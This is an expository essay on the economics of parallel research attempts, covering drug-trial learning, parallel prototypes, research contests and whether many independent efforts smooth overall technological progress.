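Gerlach, Roende and Stahl show in *Market and Technical Risk in R&D* that when projects are very likely to fail, firms aim at the most valuable part of a market, since a successful firm will probably have few successful rivals there. These firms may still use different technologies, so counting independent attempts requires data on both what firms want to make and how they are trying to make it.

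Drug development provides such data, because companies disclose both the disease and the molecular mechanism that each drug targets. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) used records of drug projects from 1997 to 2014 to study how companies responded when a rival's drug failed. It followed drugs in phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Because rivals' failures came at different times for different projects, Krieger could compare how often companies dropped a project after such news with how often they dropped similar projects without it. The comparison allowed for the usual life cycle of a trial.

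On average, a rival drug's failure had almost no effect on whether companies dropped their own projects. But when the failed drug used the same mechanism, companies became 23% more likely to drop theirs. The rate more than doubled if the failed drug also targeted the same disease, and rose by 18% if it targeted a different one. A failure in the same disease with a different mechanism had no effect on average, but in markets with few competitors it made companies less likely to quit, presumably because those companies had lost a rival.

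Rival companies can have separate drugs and budgets but still be testing the same idea. In 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced that a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing the failure. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of an IDO drug it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Some of these projects might have failed at about the same time for the same scientific reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger tested for this by focusing on projects that were less likely to be about to end anyway, and he concluded that it doesn't explain the results. But the two explanations have similar implications for counting independent attempts, because projects that share a mechanism tend to end together whether the cause is the science or one company learning from the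 other.

Companies save money by learning from rivals' failures. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have spent 1,683 more quarters running phase II trials, an increase of 3.7%, and that it redirected more than $2 billion of investment. Learning from rivals also gives companies a reason to choose the same approach as their rivals. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, with half due at the start. If a rival using the same approach fails before the second payment, the company can stop and save $5 million. In Krieger's data, companies with more rivals on the same technology appeared more willing to test risky projects.

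The median disease in Krieger's data had drugs in development with more than ten different mechanisms, so crowding is far from complete. Most projects could still follow one or two of those mechanisms, because the count doesn't show how evenly companies spread their projects.

*The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, a study of biotech projects, suggests that companies pay too little attention to less conspicuous failures. If so, some of them probably repeat approaches that a rival has already shown to be poor.

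Novel research may help rivals more than incremental research does. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to molecularly similar drugs that came later, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. Incremental candidates are also easier to evaluate because they rest on better-established science. A company that tries something new therefore takes on a project that is harder to judge, and competitors who build on it get part of the benefit.

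## What do more parallel attempts buy?

Firms crowd onto the same approach partly because a firm that tries a different one isn't rewarded for the help this gives its rivals. A sponsor that pays for every attempt itself doesn't have this problem, since it benefits whichever one works. In May 1942, American officials were backing five ways of producing the explosive material for an atomic bomb, and expected each to cost about $100 million. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) notes that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges seemed among the most promising in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and officials cancelled the centrifuge plant 11 months later. If they had backed only centrifuges, they would have had no uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

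### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one success, ten give 65% and twenty give 88%. Each attempt adds less than the one before. The first adds 10 percentage points, the tenth adds 3.9 and the twentieth adds 1.4.

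A sponsor should therefore keep adding attempts until the next one would cost more than it is expected to add. For a discovery worth $100 million and attempts that cost $2 million each, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts worth funding | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 97% |
| 10% | 16 | 81% |
| 5% | 18 | 60% |
| 3% | 14 | 35% |
| Under 2% | 0 | 0% |

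Scherer concludes that a sponsor should fund more attempts when success is worth more and when each attempt is less likely to succeed. The results in the table match this conclusion until the odds become very poor, when extra attempts no longer cover their cost. The formula also applies only if the attempts are independent, and they often aren't because rivals copy each other.

### Start several designs and finish one

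The table assumes that the sponsor pays for every attempt in full. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied a cheaper method in which the sponsor starts several designs, learns which are promising and drops the rest. He wrote the paper at RAND, a research institute then studying how the US Air Force developed aircraft, and published a journal version in 1961.

Scherer retells an example from that version, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and testing it shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish only one, choosing a good design if it has one.

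| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

Building a second prototype saves both time and money. It costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance that every design is poor from 60% to 36%. Avoiding that outcome saves $50 million, so the expected saving is $12 million. A third prototype saves only $7.2 million, less than its cost, so it is worth building only if finishing sooner is valuable. If each month saved is worth $1 million, three prototypes are best.

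Nelson thought parallel work was most clearly justified when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when the best design was very uncertain, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. In the example, if a prototype cost more than $12 million, the second would not pay for itself without counting the time saved. If 95% of designs were good, the second would save only $2.4 million. A large advance probably widens the gap between good and poor designs, and if that gap were $20 million instead of $50 million, the second prototype would save only $4.8 million.

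RAND's summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* adds that parallel projects help only if early work can remove much of the uncertainty. If prototypes revealed nothing, the Air Force would choose among them blindly and the extra ones would be wasted. When time is short, RAND recommends running more projects and spending faster on each one.

### Trying one thing at a time

Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype. The Air Force could also build one, test it, and build another only if the first was poor. With up to three prototypes in sequence, Scherer calculates an expected cost of $80.4 million and an expected time of 65.7 months, which is cheaper but slower than any of the parallel plans. Building two prototypes at once instead is worth the extra money only if each month of delay costs more than about $510,000.

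He also objects to treating delay as a fixed cost per month. A sponsor that finishes late loses the benefits it would have had in the meantime, so the more valuable those benefits are, the more attempts it should run at once.

Scherer then compared schedules for research with very long odds, like the early search for new drugs. Each trial takes a year, costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and future money is discounted at 6% a year. The sponsor chooses the most profitable number of trials for each schedule and stops once a trial succeeds. His figures imply the following:

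| Years over which trials are spread | Trials planned | Trials run on average | Chance of success | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.0 years |
| 2 | 174 | 123 | 83% | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 222 | 126 | 89% | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 264 | 127 | 93% | 1.9 years |

Spreading the trials over two years raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points and adds only 14% to the average number of trials, because the sponsor often doesn't need the second batch. It also raises profits substantially, but adding a third or fourth year makes little difference. Working in sequence is more attractive if researchers learn from failures, and less so if simultaneous projects can help each other.

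A single sponsor can choose to run attempts one after another, but firms in a race run them at the same time, because a firm that waits to see whether its rival fails will lose the prize if the rival succeeds.

Scherer also considered research in which many attempts succeed but only a few are worth much. He simulated throwing darts at random at boards of 100 payoffs drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The average payoff was $7,032, but the largest on each board averaged $334,532 and ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124 across 40 boards. If each throw cost $6,000, a sponsor with perfect aim would throw 22 darts, one at each payoff above $6,000. A sponsor throwing at random made the most with 50 darts, an average profit of $149,829.

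Much of that profit was probably luck. Fifty average payoffs are worth $351,600, which leaves only about $50,000 after paying for the throws. The expected profit is even lower because some darts land on a payoff that the sponsor has already won. Scherer says only that when attempts barely break even, the best number is between 15 and 40. With payoffs this uneven, 40 simulated boards are too few to estimate the best number precisely.

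### Why each entrant in a contest may try less

So far the sponsor has decided how much work to do. But a sponsor that hires outside researchers often can't see how hard they work, and a court can't verify whether the results are good enough. The sponsor can avoid both problems by running a research contest, which gives a prize set in advance to the best entry. The entrants decide how hard to work, and that decision may depend on how many rivals they have.

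Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, concluded that a sponsor shouldn't let everyone enter, because each researcher puts in less effort as the number of contestants grows. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) found that it may be best to admit only two. Two entrants are enough to create competition, and if they are equally able, each still has a 50% chance of winning. A small contest also costs less to judge.

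Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, study when this reasoning holds. In their model, each entrant makes attempts of random quality, paying *c* for each one, and stops when it has one good enough to submit. The best submission wins a prize *W*. Suppose there are *N* entrants and all of them stop at the first attempt in the top *q* of the quality distribution. Another attempt has a probability *q* of being good enough, and then a 1 in *N* chance of winning. An attempt that only just meets the standard will lose to the others, so it is worth nothing, and the chance to keep trying must be worth nothing too. The cost of one more attempt therefore equals its expected winnings:

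*c* = *qW* / *N*, which means *q* = *Nc* / *W*

With a prize of $100,000 and attempts that cost $1,000 each, each entrant in a two-person contest stops after making an attempt in the top 2%. With ten entrants, each stops after making one in the top 10%. The table also shows a version in which each entrant can make at most two attempts and must give up the first to make the second.

| Entrants | No limit: quality at which an entrant stops | No limit: average attempts per entrant | No limit: average position of the winning entry | Two attempts at most: quality at which an entrant keeps its first |
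|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top 2% | 50 | Top 0.67% | Top 39% |
| 5 | Top 5% | 20 | Top 0.83% | Top 24% |
| 10 | Top 10% | 10 | Top 0.91% | Top 16% |
| 50 | Top 50% | 2 | Top 0.98% | Top 8% |
| 80 | Top 80% | 1.25 | Top 0.99% | Top 75% |

When attempts are unlimited, the entrants make 100 attempts in total on average and spend the whole $100,000, regardless of how many entrants there are. Adding entrants makes each one accept a lower-quality result, so the winning entry gets worse. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that two entrants are best in this case, whatever the distribution of quality.

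When entrants are limited to two attempts, however, each becomes more selective as the field grows from 2 to 50, because a mediocre entry has little chance against many rivals. With 80 entrants, each one's chance of winning is so small that a second attempt is seldom worth $1,000. Taylor had claimed that entrants always become less selective as others join, even when attempts are limited. Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace this error to a term missing from his derivation. Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor (2026) independently found the same omission.

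Larger fields also make more attempts when attempts are limited. Two entrants make about three attempts in total, compared with about 96 for 50 entrants. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much better the best one is likely to be. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of ten attempts averages 91 and the best of twenty averages 95. In a heavy-tailed distribution where a result twice as good is four times as rare, the best of twenty is on average 41% better than the best of ten. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that heavy tails favour larger fields when attempts are limited.

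### When a sponsor should let everyone in

In 1418, the officials building Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way of building its dome, a problem unsolved for 50 years. They received more than a dozen designs and chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. A contest with two carefully chosen entrants might well have left him out.

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argue that the sponsor of an innovation contest cares about the best entry rather than the average one. A research department, for example, would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 101 good ones. In their model, each entrant puts in less effort when there are more entrants, but the solutions are more diverse, and the gain from diversity sometimes outweighs the loss of effort.

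They distinguish three kinds of project by what determines the quality of an entry. In expertise-based projects, such as adapting a standard chemical process, quality depends only on the entrant's knowledge and effort. In ideation projects, such as designing a logo, entrants can't be sure what the sponsor will like. In trial-and-error projects, entrants can't tell how good a solution is until they test it, so they improve their results by running more experiments.

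Suppose an entry's score is the sum of an effort part and a luck part, and increasing the field from two entrants to ten lowers the effort part from 60 to 40. If luck adds or subtracts up to 20 points, the average winning score falls from 67 to 56. If luck adds or subtracts up to 50 points, the average winning score rises from 77 to 81, because the gain from taking the best of ten draws instead of two exceeds the 20 points lost from lower effort.

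Later theorists reached the same conclusion under more general assumptions. According to *Parallel Innovation Contests* (Körpeoğlu, Korpeoglu and Hafalır, 2020), Terwiesch and Xu found that free entry was best, but Ales and colleagues showed in 2017 that this is true only when the quality of solutions is uncertain enough.

### Nearly 10,000 software contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested these ideas with data from 2001 to 2007 on the elite division of TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests then checked their code. Correct solutions earned more points if they were finished sooner.

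TopCoder divided the contestants, often several hundred, into virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Every room worked on the same problems, but people competed mainly within their own room, where their rank determined any cash prize. The data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems, counting each room's work on a problem as one contest.

Comparing large contests with small ones could be misleading, because an easy problem or a big prize may attract more people. Boudreau and colleagues therefore compared rooms working on the same problem at the same time. The rooms differed in size mostly by accident, because the number of contestants was seldom a multiple of 20 and some people who had signed up didn't appear. The absentees hadn't seen the problems or their rivals, so they weren't avoiding a difficult contest. The researchers also adjusted for the contestants' skill ratings, including the average,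 spread and highest rating in each room.

Each additional rival lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points, from an average of 283. Going from 15 contestants to 20 would lower it by about 23 points, or 8%. Contestants could look for errors in each other's code after the 75 minutes, and some of the decline could have come from more rivals finding more errors. But scores recorded before this stage fell by almost the same amount. The decline was also similar when TopCoder offered no cash prize, which suggests people cared about their chance of coming first and not only about money.

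An extra rival lowered the median score by 1.68 points and the 90th-percentile score by 9.39. Boudreau and colleagues caution that the larger drop among high scorers might partly reflect the scoring system, because a contestant whose score is already near zero can't lose many points. The best score in the room fell by only 0.88 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The added chance of an exceptional solution roughly made up for the weaker effort.

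The effect also depended on how uncertain the problem was. TopCoder sorted its problems into 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry and sorting, and about half the problems drew on more than one area. Problems in a single area usually had a standard method. One asked how far a stack of playing cards could extend over the edge of a table, which took only simple mathematics, and 82% of the 264 solutions submitted were correct. A problem about basketball tactics combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed the tests.

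| Change in score for each extra rival | All problems | Problems in one area | Problems in several areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.63 | −8.07 | −2.32 |
| Best score in the room | −0.88 | −5.46 | +2.19 |

Extra rivals clearly did less harm when a problem combined several areas. It is less certain that they improved the best score, because the published standard errors imply an uncertainty nearly as large as the 2.19-point gain. Boudreau and colleagues recommend free entry only for highly uncertain problems. The data support limiting entry for routine problems more strongly than opening it for uncertain ones.

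In 99% of the contests Boudreau and colleagues studied, there were 15 to 20 contestants, so the study can't show whether two would have been better than 15. The average effect was almost the same when they added contests with fewer than 15 or more than 20 people. They also inferred effort from scores. Contestants could vary how hard they concentrated for 75 minutes, but a firm in a research race can also hire people, buy equipment or quit. The problems were much smaller than most industrial research, and professionals had designed them to be solvable. Boudreau and colleagues expect many real innovation problems to be more uncertain, which would make extra attempts more valuable.

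### More attempts from the same people

A sponsor can also get more attempts without finding more people. InnoCentive, which runs contests for companies with scientific problems, lets its members enter as many contests as they like. The Gates Foundation, which held 14 health contests in 2016, allowed each person to enter only one. Körpeoğlu and colleagues interviewed staff at InnoCentive and Topcoder and built a model to compare these policies.

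In one model of innovation contests, people who enter several contests divide their effort among them, but each contest receives more entries. Work done for one contest, such as a literature review, can also reduce the effort needed to enter another on the same subject. Letting people enter several contests is better for sponsors when the quality of solutions is very uncertain, while limiting them to one can be better when sponsors want routine work, such as finding software bugs. If some contests seek novel solutions and others routine ones, allowing people to enter several raises sponsors' average profit, but sponsors of the routine contests may earn less.

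Each sponsor's profit rises with the number of contests only up to a point, because people eventually spread their effort too thinly or skip some contests. The best number of contests is larger when the quality of solutions is more uncertain. These results come from a model, not a comparison of real contests. They suggest that a field can make more attempts without adding researchers, provided that no attempt needs a researcher's full attention.

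## Do more independent efforts make total progress smoother?

A sponsor that funds twenty attempts instead of ten is more likely to get at least one success. When the work goes on for years and many attempts succeed, good and bad luck also begin to cancel out. Insurers rely on the same effect. They can't tell whether one house will burn down next year, but an insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses can predict its total claims closely. The prediction fails if an earthquake damages all the houses at once, or if one client owns most of the property. Luck in research can fail to cancel out for similar reasons, and for some that insurers don't face.

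### Equal steps at random times

Take an industry that advances in steps of equal size, which arrive at random at a total rate of *L* a year. A series of Loury's races would behave this way if each began as soon as the last one ended. Divide *T* years into very short intervals of length d*t*. A step arrives in any one interval with probability *L*·d*t*, and for so unlikely an event the variance of the count is also *L*·d*t*. The intervals are independent, so their averages and their variances both add up, and each total is *LT*. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the coefficient of variation of progress is

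√(*LT*) / *LT* = 1 / √(*LT*)

If an industry averages four steps per period, the coefficient of variation is 50%. About one period in 11 has at most one step, and about one in 20 has eight or more. If the industry averages 100 steps, the coefficient of variation falls to 10%, and about 19 periods in 20 have between 80 and 120.

The length of the period matters as much as the rate. At four steps a year, the standard deviation of progress is 50% of the average over one year but only 10% over 25 years. Progress becomes smoother only relative to its average. If each step is worth one point, the standard deviation rises from two points for an average of four steps to ten points for an average of 100.

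The number of firms doesn't appear in the formula, so splitting a fixed *L* among more firms doesn't make progress smoother. One firm that makes four discoveries a year gives the same total rate as four firms that make one each, or forty firms that each make one every ten years. New firms smooth progress only if they raise the total rate. In the worked version of Loury's race, two firms make 2.2 discoveries a year between them and five make 4.4, so the coefficient of variation over a year falls from 67% to 47%. It would have fallen to 42% if each of the five had worked as hard as each of the two did.

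### When efforts share the same luck

Efforts are rarely independent, since rivals often choose the same promising approach. Let *c* be the correlation between any two efforts, which is 0 when their results are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. If each of *n* efforts has a variance of *v*, the variance of their total is *nv* from the efforts themselves plus *n*(*n* − 1)*cv* from the pairs. Their average then varies as much as the average of

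*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent efforts would.

| Actual efforts | Equivalent independent efforts, correlation 0.1 | Equivalent independent efforts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Any number | 10 at most | 2 at most |

Under Vickers's formula, ten firms with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3.2 firms. His formula measures how soon the first firm succeeds, while the one here measures how steady the firms' combined output is. The two also define correlation differently.

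Luck that affects all the efforts limits how much adding more of them can smooth total progress. Suppose each firm's yearly progress depends on its own luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and on a common influence, such as the price of a material they all need, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between firms is then 0.2. One firm's progress has a standard deviation of 11.2 points, the average of ten firms has 5.9, and the average of a hundred has 5.1, and adding more firms can't bring it below 5.

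Such common influences can also come from research itself. *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate and Firm Level* (Comin and Mulani, 2005) distinguishes new products, which mostly affect one industry, from general innovations that many firms can copy at once, such as mass production, the credit card and programming languages like Fortran. A new product moves customers from one firm to another, so it makes individual firms more volatile but has little effect on the economy's total. General innovations raise productivity in many firms together, and because they arrive irregularly, they make the total uneven.

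Comin and Mulani use this distinction to explain why, in the United States after the Second World War, individual firms' productivity growth became more volatile while that of the whole economy became less so. In their model, a firm can't charge others for a general innovation, so it develops one only for its own benefit, which is larger for a more valuable firm. When research on new products replaces market leaders more often, leading firms become less valuable and invest less in general innovations. The economy then has fewer innovations that affect many firms at once. With realistic parameter values, the model reproduces about half of the fall in the economy's volatility and three-quarters of the rise in firms' volatility.

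The data fit the model in one respect. Industries whose research spending rose more also saw a larger fall in the correlation between their growth and that of other industries, though something else may have caused both changes. The model has a fixed number of producers, so its result concerns how often leaders lose their position, not how many firms there are. Steadier total growth may also be a bad sign, because it comes partly from fewer general innovations. Comin and Mulani find that average growth could rise or fall.

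Even weak correlations matter when there are many firms. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) found that the correlation between the yearly growth rates of the 100 largest American firms was 0.02 for sales per employee and 0.07 for total sales. He concluded that most of what happens to a large firm is specific to that firm. But by the formula above, 100 equal firms would count as about 34 independent ones if their correlation were 0.02, and only about 13 if it were 0.07.

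### Large firms don't average out

The calculation so far gives every firm the same weight. If firms instead supply different shares of the total, and their outputs are independent and vary by the same percentage, the variance of the total is proportional to the sum of the squared shares, which is the usual measure of concentration. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal firms whose total would be just as steady. For four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the sum is 0.30, so their total is as steady as that of 3.3 equal firms. The ten firms in the earlier example, one of which holds 91% of the market, are equivalent to 1.2 equal firms.

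Gabaix applied this to whole economies. Growth in output per employee at a typical large American firm varies by about 12 percentage points a year. If the economy consisted of a million independent firms of equal size, these variations would almost completely cancel out, and total growth would vary by only 0.012 percentage points. Growth in actual economies varies by around one point. Economists usually attribute the difference to influences that affect every firm, such as wars, inflation and government policy.

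Gabaix's explanation is that a few firms are enormous. He measured each firm's size by its sales relative to national output, and found that the square root of the sum of the squared sizes was 5.3% in the United States in 2008. Multiplying 5.3% by 12 gives a variation of 0.63 points in productivity. In this respect, the US economy, with its millions of firms, behaves like one with about 360 equal firms. The same measure of firm size averages 22% across countries, equivalent to about 21 equal firms. As an extreme case, Gabaix cites an OECD estimate that Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth in 2000.

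He then tested whether the luck of individual firms affects total output. For each year he took the growth of the 100 largest firms, subtracted the average growth of large firms, and added up the remainders, weighting each by the firm's size. This sum explained about a third of the variation in American output growth. Gabaix acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate, because a boom may lift some large firms more than others. Subtracting the average for each firm's industry deals with part of the problem. His data cover output and productivity, so they show how large firms affect a total but don't directly measure discoveries.

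This result seems to conflict with the earlier one, in which splitting a fixed rate of discovery among more firms made no difference, but the two calculations treat a large firm differently. The earlier one treats it as a collection of unrelated projects, whose successes are as independent as those of many small firms, so only the total number of projects matters. This one counts the whole firm as one effort, because projects that share managers, methods and budgets tend to do well or badly together. Gabaix gives the example of Walmart, which would not become steadier by doubling its number of shops, because whatever happened to Walmart would affect the new shops too.

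If a firm were a collection of independent units, doubling its size would cut its volatility by 29%. Gabaix reports that among firms listed on American stock markets, doubling the size goes with a cut of only about 11%, and he suspects the true figure for all firms is smaller. This evidence suggests that one laboratory with ten projects smooths progress less than ten separate laboratories with one project each, unless the ten laboratories all copy one another.

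### When a few successes supply most of the value

Steps, like firms, differ in size, and the same sum of squares measures how this affects smoothness. In the earlier example, the frontier rises by 30 steps of one point and one step of 70. The sum of squared shares is 0.493, so the 31 steps make progress only about as smooth as two equal steps would.

A heavy tail makes this problem worse as the number of projects grows. Suppose the smallest possible payoff is 1 and the chance that a project's payoff exceeds *x* is *x*^(−1.5). This is a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5, and a lower exponent makes huge payoffs more common. Among *N* projects, the expected number with payoffs above *x* is *Nx*^(−1.5), which equals one when *x* is *N*^(2/3), so the largest payoff is typically about that size. The average payoff is 3, so with 1,000 projects the largest is about 100 and the total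 about 3,000. With a million projects, the largest is about 10,000 and the total about 3 million.

With a thousand times as many projects, the largest payoff's share of the total falls from about 3.3% to 0.33%. The typical fluctuation, meaning how far the total usually is from its expected value as a percentage of that value, also falls tenfold, because the few largest payoffs account for most of the uncertainty about the total. The coefficient of variation doesn't exist in this example because the standard deviation is infinite. If very large payoffs were rare enough for the standard deviation to be finite, the typical fluctuation would have fallen about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000.

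Gabaix proved the general rule in his study of firm sizes, and the same arithmetic gives the following for projects:

| Tail exponent | Fall in relative fluctuation when projects increase from 1,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | 32-fold |
| 1.5 | 10-fold |
| 1.2 | 3-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold |
| Below 1 | None |

With an exponent below 1, even the average payoff is infinite, and the total remains unpredictable however many projects are added. If the exponent is 0.65, the total is on average just under three times the largest single payoff, whether there are a thousand projects or a million.

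Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, studied eight datasets on inventions and innovations by companies and universities. The best 10% took between 48% and 93% of the total returns, depending on the dataset. They concluded that a government shouldn't judge a technology programme by its many failures, and that it must often support a sizeable number of projects to be confident of a notable success. They also concluded that returns are so uneven that the total from even a large portfolio remains substantially variable.

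Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, estimated tail exponents from roughly the most valuable quarter of each data set. Only the two samples of new drugs had exponents above 1. Taken literally, the other exponents would mean that larger portfolios don't help at all. But the Pareto distribution seldom fits a whole data set well. Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the payoffs follow a bell curve, usually fits better. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, had reached the same conclusion from a smaller collection of data.

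A lognormal distribution has a finite variance, so luck averages out over enough successes. The number needed depends on *s*, the standard deviation of the logarithms. The share of the top 10% is Φ(*s* − 1.28), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *N* successes arriving at random make progress as smooth as *N*e^(−*s*²) equal steps would. The last column of this table applies these formulas to the shares that Scherer and colleagues report. With equal steps, the industry would need 100 successes.

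| Data | Share of total taken by the top 10% | Tail exponent | Successes needed for a coefficient of variation of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 48% | 1.36 | 460 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 55% | 1.22 | 720 |
| Start-ups backed by venture capital | 62% | 0.97 | 1,200 |
| German patents kept for their full term | 88% | 0.87 | 42,000 |
| Royalties on six universities' patents, 1991 | 93% | 0.64 | 200,000 |

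The last two figures are rough, because a small change in the share changes them a lot. All the samples measure money, and a modest technical advance can earn a great deal if it serves a large market. The drug and German patent samples leave out projects that never reached the market or that their owners abandoned early, so the payoffs of all the projects that companies started would be even more uneven.

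The start-ups show how much can depend on a single success. Scherer and colleagues followed 110 high-technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986, and calculated what $1,000 set aside for each would have become by the end of 1995. The total was $534,580, only slightly more than the same money would have earned in the NASDAQ index. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of the total. The initial search had missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have grown to $129,958, or 24% of the value of all the others together.

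Almost nothing distinguished most of the winners early on. The companies' monthly share prices moved much like a random walk, rising or falling by unpredictable percentages, and their values became steadily more unequal between 1987 and 1995. Repeated random percentage changes are enough to produce a lognormal distribution, because a lucky company's successive gains multiply. Chance alone can therefore leave a few firms with most of the total value, even when many firms start out equal.

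### When only the best result counts

Good and bad luck across independent efforts average out in a total, but not in the frontier, which depends only on the best result. How the frontier changes as attempts increase depends on how common very good results are.

The table compares three distributions of results for a single attempt. In the bounded case, results are spread evenly between 0 and 32. In the exponential case, results average 10 and high ones become steadily rarer. In the Pareto case, results start at 10 and have a tail exponent of 3. With these parameters, the best of ten attempts averages about 29 in every case. Each cell gives the average of the best result, with its standard deviation in brackets.

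| Attempts | Bounded | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.1 (2.7) | 29.3 (12.4) | 29.5 (19.7) |
| 100 | 31.7 (0.3) | 51.9 (12.8) | 62.9 (42.7) |
| 1,000 | 32.0 (0.03) | 74.9 (12.8) | 135 (92) |

In the bounded case, more attempts make the frontier almost perfectly predictable because it gets close to its upper limit. In the exponential case, the standard deviation hardly changes while the average rises, so the coefficient of variation falls slowly, from 42% with ten attempts to 17% with a thousand. In the Pareto case, the standard deviation grows as fast as the average, so the coefficient stays at about 68%. A hundred times as many attempts then raises the frontier a lot but doesn't make it more predictable relative to its average.

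*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves a theorem that covers all three cases. After *K* independent attempts drawn from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/*K*, multiplied by a random number that averages one. Jones compares this to temperatures in Palo Alto. If the climate isn't changing and nobody knows the past readings, today is as likely to be the hottest as any other day on record.

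The expected number of records in *K* attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*. Ten attempts produce 2.9 records on average, a hundred produce 5.2, and a thousand produce 7.5. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 2.3 steps to the frontier, so extra attempts can't smooth the frontier's progress the way they smooth a total.

The size of each step does depend on the distribution. In the bounded case, each new record closes half of the remaining gap on average, so steps shrink towards zero. In the exponential case, a new record is on average 10 points above the old one, however high that was. In the Pareto case with an exponent of 3, a new record is on average 50% better than the old one.

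*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a model of economic growth on this idea. The earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), sets out the facts the model was meant to explain. American companies had greatly increased the number of scientists and engineers they employed, while the number of patents by American inventors had stayed roughly flat and manufacturing productivity had kept rising. In the model, researchers draw random ideas for making particular products, and an idea earns a patent only if it beats the best one so far. As the best idea improves, researchers need more and more attempts to beat it, so a growing number of researchers produces a constant flow of patents.

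That constant flow yields steady percentage growth only if each patent improves on the one before by the same average percentage, whether the record is low or high. Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution has this property. The growth rate of productivity then equals the growth rate of the total stock of past research divided by the tail exponent. If that stock grows by 4% a year and the exponent is 3, productivity grows by 1.33% a year.

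In this example, each product improves in large, infrequent steps. A new record comes once in 25 years on average and brings an average improvement of 50%. Kortum's economy grows smoothly only because he assumes an unlimited number of products, whose separate jumps average out. Over 25 years, the coefficient of variation of progress is 141% for one product, 14% for 100 and 1.4% for 10,000. The example exaggerates the size of the steps, since the econometric estimates Kortum cites imply an exponent above 10 and average improvements of no more than about 11%. The exponent doesn't affect how often records occur.

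The long-run rate of records hardly depends on the number of firms either. If new entrants permanently double research, records at first come twice as often. But the stock of past attempts then grows faster, so each attempt becomes less likely to beat the record, and the rate drifts back to one record per product every 25 years. Productivity ends up 26% higher than it would have been, but progress is as lumpy as before. In the first calculation, where every success added a step, doubling research would have made progress permanently smoother.

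Jones doubts that ideas must follow a Pareto distribution. He treats an idea as a recipe that combines existing ingredients, so *N* ingredients make 2^*N* possible recipes. If researchers try every recipe from a steadily growing list of ingredients, the number of attempts grows so fast that even an exponential distribution gives steady growth. Progress comes in much smaller steps than in Kortum's model. Going from 100 ingredients to 200 doubles productivity and sets about 69 records, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 sets about 690. In Kortum's model with an exponent of 3, every doubling takes about two records.

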